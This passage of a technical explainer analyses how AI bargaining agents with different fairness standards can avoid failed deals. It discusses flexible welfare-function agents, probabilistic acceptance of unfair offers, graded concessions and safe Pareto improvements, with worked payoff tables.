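1. The agent picks a welfare function from W, at random or by preference, and plays its part in the corresponding cooperative policy.
2. If the partner's moves don't fit that policy, the agent checks whether they fit a different welfare function.
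3. If they do, the agent draws again from W and continues without punishing.
4. If they don't, the agent treats the moves as defection and punishes them, as the original algorithm does.

Suppose both agents in the repeated running example accept both standards, and each draws one at random with equal chances, drawing again after every mismatch. Their choices match half the time, so they lose one round on average before they settle. They settle on B or S with equal probability, so their expected payoffs are (3,1.5) per round from then on, without a shared coin. If agent 2 accepts only the standard that selects S, agent 1 keeps drawing until it reaches S too, and both then get 2 per round.

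In this game, Stastny and colleagues found that coordination failed only when the two agents' sets shared no welfare function. The table adds scores for flexible agents to the earlier scores from the bargaining Coin Game.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2: utilitarian only | Player 2: inequity-averse only | Player 2: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
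| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making just one player flexible recovers most of the lost score. The worst score, 0.12, rises to 0.69 if player 2 becomes flexible and to 0.91 if player 1 does. But flexibility can also lower the score when the players already agree. With a utilitarian player 1, the score is 0.69 if player 2 is flexible and 0.82 if player 2 is also utilitarian. In theory, accepting more welfare functions should leave neither player worse off, so the trained agents may have lost payoff while searching for a common standard.

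A larger drawback is that partners can exploit a flexible agent. A stubborn agent gets its favourite deal from a flexible one, but two stubborn agents get nothing. If two companies each choose between a flexible and a stubborn agent, their long-run payoffs are the same as in the earlier choice between a selfish agent and one with a self-serving reference.

An agent can also exploit its partner by drawing unevenly. If agent 1 picks B nine times in ten and agent 2 draws evenly, they settle on B nine times in ten, and agent 1's average payoff rises to 3.8. If agent 2 responds by picking S nine times in ten, they again settle on each concert equally often, but lose an average of about 4.6 rounds first.

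### Why robustness makes an agent exploitable

A better method of adapting cannot remove this problem. As argued earlier, policies from the equilibria at (4,1) and (2,2) get at most (2,1) when they meet. If agent 1's policy gave more than 1 to an agent 2 that insists on S, agent 2 would gain by insisting, so the policy would be exploitable.

Stastny and colleagues state the limit for each player as the lower of its payoffs in the two equilibria. In the running example, this is the player's payoff under its partner's standard. Two flexible agents average more than this limit, but only because each would also give way to a stubborn partner.

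The agents must coordinate to reach even (2,1). They could use a joint lottery that selects B, S or no deal with equal probability, but policies trained without such a lottery may get nothing.

The algorithm is also limited in practice because the designer has to list the acceptable welfare functions in advance and the agent still has to know its partner's rewards. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents that can discuss the principles behind different bargaining solutions, but they have not built such agents.

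### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

An agent can cooperate with a partner that has a different standard of fairness without rewarding the partner for inventing that standard. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposes that an agent accept an unfair deal only if its partner also gets less than it would from the deal the agent considers fair.

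The example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma in which constant defection gives (8,8) and constant cooperation gives (12,12). Suppose you consider (12,12) fair and your partner considers (11,13) fair. If you accept (11,13), your partner gains by holding to its standard. If you both settle for (10,11), your partner gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing with you, but you both still do better than with constant defection.

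A reader's comment on Yudkowsky's post gives a version for cases with no such intermediate deal. You accept (11,13) with 80 per cent probability and otherwise defect. Your partner then expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, so it gains nothing by holding to its standard, and it loses by doing so if you accept with a slightly lower probability.

In the running example, agent 2 considers (2,2) fair, which would give agent 1 a payoff of 2. If agent 1 proposes a point on the frontier where agent 1's payoff is v_1, agent 2 should accept with a probability just under 2/v_1.

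| Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 accepts with probability just under | Expected payoffs close to |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 1.75) | 0.80 | (2, 1.4) |
| (3, 1.5) | 0.67 | (2, 1) |
| (4, 1) | 0.50 | (2, 0.5) |

Agent 2 always accepts (2,2). Every other proposal gives agent 1 slightly less than 2 on average, so a selfish agent 1 that knows the rule proposes (2,2). The next table compares this with the responses of selfish and envious agents. In the middle column, agent 1 always proposes (4,1). In the last column, agent 1 knows agent 2's policy and makes the proposal that suits agent 1 best.

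| Agent 2's response | Agent 1 always proposes (4, 1) | Agent 1 adapts its proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish: accepts any positive offer | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Envious, with α_2 = 1 | (0, 0) | (3, 1.5) |
| Accepts with probability just under 2/v_1 | Nearly (2, 0.5) | (2, 2) |

Agent 2 gets more under the probabilistic rule than under envy in both columns. Refusing an offer with certainty, as an envious agent does, punishes a proposer with a fixed policy more than necessary and leaves agent 2 with less. But an envious agent also accepts some unfair offers with certainty, so an adaptable proposer can keep more than its fair share.

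No envy weight can make agent 2 refuse offers at random. After agent 1 makes an offer, agent 2's expected utility is linear in its probability of accepting, so unless it is indifferent, it does best by always accepting or always refusing. The designer therefore has to build random refusal into the policy and prevent the agent from overriding it. Agent 1 also has to believe that the refusals will happen, since a selfish agent 2 would gain by accepting any offer.

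The calculation uses only agent 1's gains from the proposed deal and from the fair one, so it doesn't require a common unit once agent 2 has its reference. It can still fail if agent 1 misreports its payoffs. If agent 1 claims that (4,1) is worth only 3 to it, agent 2 accepts with probability 2/3, and agent 1 actually gets 2.67 on average.

Repeated offers weaken the rule too. If agent 1 can propose (4,1) twice and agent 2 accepts each time with a probability of one half, agent 1 succeeds three times in four and gets 3 on average. To keep the chance of acceptance over the whole negotiation to one half, agent 2 must accept each of the two offers with a probability of at most about 0.29. Yudkowsky makes the related point that selling someone half as many paperclips as they wanted is no penalty if they can buy the rest from someone else on the same terms.

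Both agents may use the rule at once. Suppose each names its favourite deal and, independently, is willing to accept the other's with probability one half. If both are willing, they toss a coin. They then reach a deal three times in four, and their expected payoffs are (2.25,1.125). Each agent gets more this way than by adopting the other's standard, so each again has an incentive to insist on its own. To remove that incentive, both have to lower the probability to about 0.42, which reduces the expected payoffs to (2,1).

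### Graded concessions and skewed claims

Yudkowsky's own version uses lists of deals instead of a lottery. Each agent's list starts with the deal it considers fair, and each later deal is worse for both sides and more unfair to that agent, as in (100,100), (98,99), (96,98). The agents look for a deal that both lists allow and make no deal if they find none.

In the running example, suppose agent 2 will accept less than 2, but deducts 0.1 from agent 1's payoff for each unit it gives up. Agent 1 starts from (4,1) and deducts 0.05 from agent 2's payoff for each unit it gives up. The two lines of concessions meet at about (1.89,0.89). As the deductions shrink toward zero, the meeting point approaches (2,1).

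In a reply to the post, Armstrong proposes removing the deductions, so that each agent gets what the other considers fair for it. This gives exactly (2,1). An agent's claim then doesn't affect its own payoff, so it has no selfish reason either to skew the claim or to be honest. Suppose agent 2 really considers (3,1.5) fair. It gets 1 whether it says so or claims (2,2), but the false claim lowers agent 1's payoff from 3 to 2. Slight ill will would be enough to make agent 2 lie. If agent 1's deduction of 0.05 per unit were kept, the lie would lower agent 2's payoff by about 0.05.

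Larger deductions deter more lies but waste more when the disagreement is honest. An agent that deducts from the other side's payoff also reduces its own, because the other side will then concede less. Each agent therefore has a reason to keep its deductions small.

The penalty has to be more severe if some agents in the population always give in to skewed claims, a case considered in another comment under the post. If a fraction q of agents in the role of agent 2 always accept (4,1) and the others accept it with probability p, then insisting on (4,1) gives agent 1 an average of 4q + 4p(1 − q). To keep this below 2, p must be less than (1 − 2q)/(2(1 − q)). When a fifth of these agents always accept, the limit on p falls from 0.5 to 0.375. When half do, agent 1 isn't deterred even if the rest always refuse.

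### Guaranteeing a minimum

Agents that can't agree on a fair deal may still agree to make failure less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' strategies that leaves every agent at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. For example, two parties that would go to war over a territory could hold a lottery instead, with each side's chance of winning equal to its chance of winning the war.

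DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, look for an improvement that each agent would choose on its own. Each agent submits a computer program that can read the other's program before acting. Their guarantee concerns the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each agent the lowest payoff it receives in any efficient outcome. In the running example, agent 1's lowest efficient payoff is 2, at (2,2), and agent 2's is 1, at (4,1), so the Pareto meet minimum is (2,1).

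The programs reach it as follows:

1. Each program contains a default program, which bargains as its owner would otherwise have wanted.
2. If the defaults produce an inefficient result, each program names a set of better outcomes that it would accept. The set can depend on the other program.
3. If the sets overlap, a rule known to both selects an outcome from the overlap that is efficient within it. Otherwise, the default result stands.

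Suppose the defaults fail and produce (0,0). DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agent 1 loses nothing by adding all outcomes from (2,1) to (4,1) to its set. These outcomes give agent 2 exactly 1, which is what agent 2 would get by conceding completely, so the addition gives agent 2 no reason to bargain harder. Agent 2 can likewise add all outcomes from (2,1) to (2,2), which give agent 1 exactly 2. The two additions share only (2,1), so if both agents make them, they can agree on that point without first agreeing on what is fair.

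The argument does not extend to more generous offers. If agent 1 also offered (3,1.5), an agent 2 that would have accepted (4,1) could remove (4,1) from its set to get (3,1.5) instead. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that for some beliefs, agents have no incentive to guarantee more than the minimum.

The sets have to be conditional because an added outcome can displace a better one. Against some partners, agent 1 might have ended up at (3,0.9). If its set always included (2,1), the rule might select (2,1) instead, leaving agent 1 one unit worse off.

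The proof assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, can read and trust each other's programs, can use joint lotteries, and commit without influencing each other's choice. Each must also believe that its partner won't respond to the added outcomes by withdrawing others. An agent then never expects to lose by adding outcomes, but it might not expect to gain either. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent adds them.

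Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that Yudkowsky's procedure also guarantees the minimum if everyone uses it. Their paper adds the argument that each agent would choose to take part.

### Objections to the guarantee

An April 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues did this work, lists several weaknesses in the work. One is the assumption about how partners that opt out behave. Such a partner might not examine a program in detail and might demand more from any agent that accepts safe improvements. The published algorithm also offers the minimum even to partners that become more aggressive in renegotiation, which invites exploitation. The agenda suggests making the offer conditional, but the Center has not yet formally confirmed that this works. The Center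 also wants to relax the assumption of simultaneous commitment.

With a fallback, agents may also demand more, because failing to agree does them less harm. In the choice between flexible and stubborn agents without a fallback, company 1 gets nothing if both agents are stubborn and 2 if only agent 2 is, so it has a reason to avoid stubbornness. If the fallback gives stubborn pairs (2,1), company 1 gets 2 against a stubborn partner whichever agent it chooses, and a stubborn agent still gets it one unit more against a flexible partner. Company 2 is in the same position, so both can be expected to choose stubborn agents and end up at (2,1). Both then do worse than the (2.67,1.33) they averaged earlier by randomising without a fallback.

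To prevent this, the agenda proposes participation independence, which requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its partner had refused the fallback. To check this, the partner has to verify what the agent would have done in a situation that didn't occur, which is harder than observing what it does.

The guarantee also depends on what the agents maximise. With the references (4,1) and (2,2), the agents' utilities at (2,1) are 2 − 2α and 1 − α. If α exceeds 1, both prefer no deal to (2,1), and no feasible deal is an improvement for both. The fallback can help the owners of such agents only if the owners tell the agents to calculate it from payoffs instead of utilities.

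### When the two bounds coincide

In the running example, (2,1) is both the most that two unexploitable policies with different standards can get and the least that the renegotiating programs guarantee. These bounds are equal because the agents' standards select opposite ends of the frontier. If agent 2 considered (3,1.5) fair instead, the ceiling on the unexploitable policies would rise to (3,1), but the Pareto meet minimum would still be (2,1) because it is calculated from every efficient outcome. As long as both standards select efficient outcomes, the ceiling is never below the minimum.

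The guaranteed minimum can also be no better than having no deal. If two agents divide a sum of 10 and get nothing without a deal, the efficient outcomes include (10,0) and (0,10), so the guaranteed payoffs are (0,0). Armstrong's rule would give (4,4) to agents that consider (6,4) and (4,6) fair. The guarantee is most valuable when failing to reach a deal is worse for both sides than complete surrender, as in Macé and colleagues' example of mutually assured destruction.

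### Improvements that leave the incentives unchanged

Renegotiation reduces the harm from a mismatch but leaves the other outcomes unchanged, so it can encourage stubbornness. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) study a method that preserves the whole structure of the game. The players commit to playing a symbolic "token game" and then acting in the real game according to the result. Each player's payoff v becomes mv + b, with m positive, so they face the same strategic choices as before and can expect to play the same way. If every outcome is at least as good for both players as before and some are better, they gain without having to agree on how they would have played.

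This doesn't work in the running example without side payments. The outcomes (4,1) and (2,2) are both efficient, so neither can become better for one agent without becoming worse for the other. Agent 1's payoffs of 4 and 2 must therefore stay the same, which forces m = 1 and b = 0. Both agents' payoffs from a mismatch then stay at zero. Letting the agents destroy some of their payoff doesn't help either.

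Payments allow an improvement if the agents can transfer payoff to each other without loss. Agent 1's payoffs can become v_1/2 + 2 while agent 2's stay the same.

| Result of the symbolic game | Original payoffs | Payoffs with payments |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Both choose S | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Different choices | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |

Agent 1 receives the entire gain. Agent 2 has no reason to object if it cares only about its own payoff, but if its reference point is equal payoffs, it is now behind at all three outcomes. A gain for one agent can therefore make an inequity-averse agent worse off by its own standard.

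Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe sharing the gain by selling a contract to an outsider. In the running example, the agents would always choose B in the real game and pay each other so that each ends up with its original payoff from the symbolic result. The contract holder gets what is left over, which is 5 after a mismatch, 1 if both chose S and nothing if both chose B. If everyone expects the mixed equilibrium described at the start, the contract is worth 3. Selling it at that price and sharing the proceeds equally raises the agents' average payoffs from (1.33,0.67) to (2.83,2.17). The buyer must not influence how the agents play, and the agents must not learn the price until afterwards.

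In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements more common and more valuable, but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use.

### Which rule suits which conditions

The table assumes the running example with agent 1 holding (4,1) fair and agent 2 holding (2,2) fair.

| Conditions | Suitable rule | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Many rounds with the same partner, whose moves are visible | Accept several norms | (3, 1.5) on average if both agents do so, after some lost rounds |
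| One offer, and a responder that can bind itself to refuse at random | Accept with a limited probability | (2, 2) if the proposer knows the rule and adapts, nearly (2, 0.5) if it always proposes (4, 1) |
| Both agents can state their standards and carry out inefficient deals | Graded concessions | Slightly below (2, 1) |
| Both agents can read and trust each other's programs | Guarantee the Pareto meet minimum | At least (2, 1) |

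Accepting several norms requires the least commitment, but a designer who expects stubborn partners should limit how far the agent gives way. This is easier in repeated games, because the agent can refuse in a visible pattern instead of at random. If agent 2 insists on S, agent 1 can choose S in just under half the rounds and B in the rest. Agent 2 then averages slightly less than the 1 it would get at (4,1), and it can confirm this by counting rounds instead of trusting a hidden lottery. Agent 1 also averages only about 1 while the dispute lasts, so the pattern is worthwhile only if agent 2 can learn from it and enough rounds remain.

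When the agents meet once, choose simultaneously and can't see each other's policies, they can't use any of these rules. Their owners would have to agree on a reference, or at least on a joint lottery, before deploying the agents.
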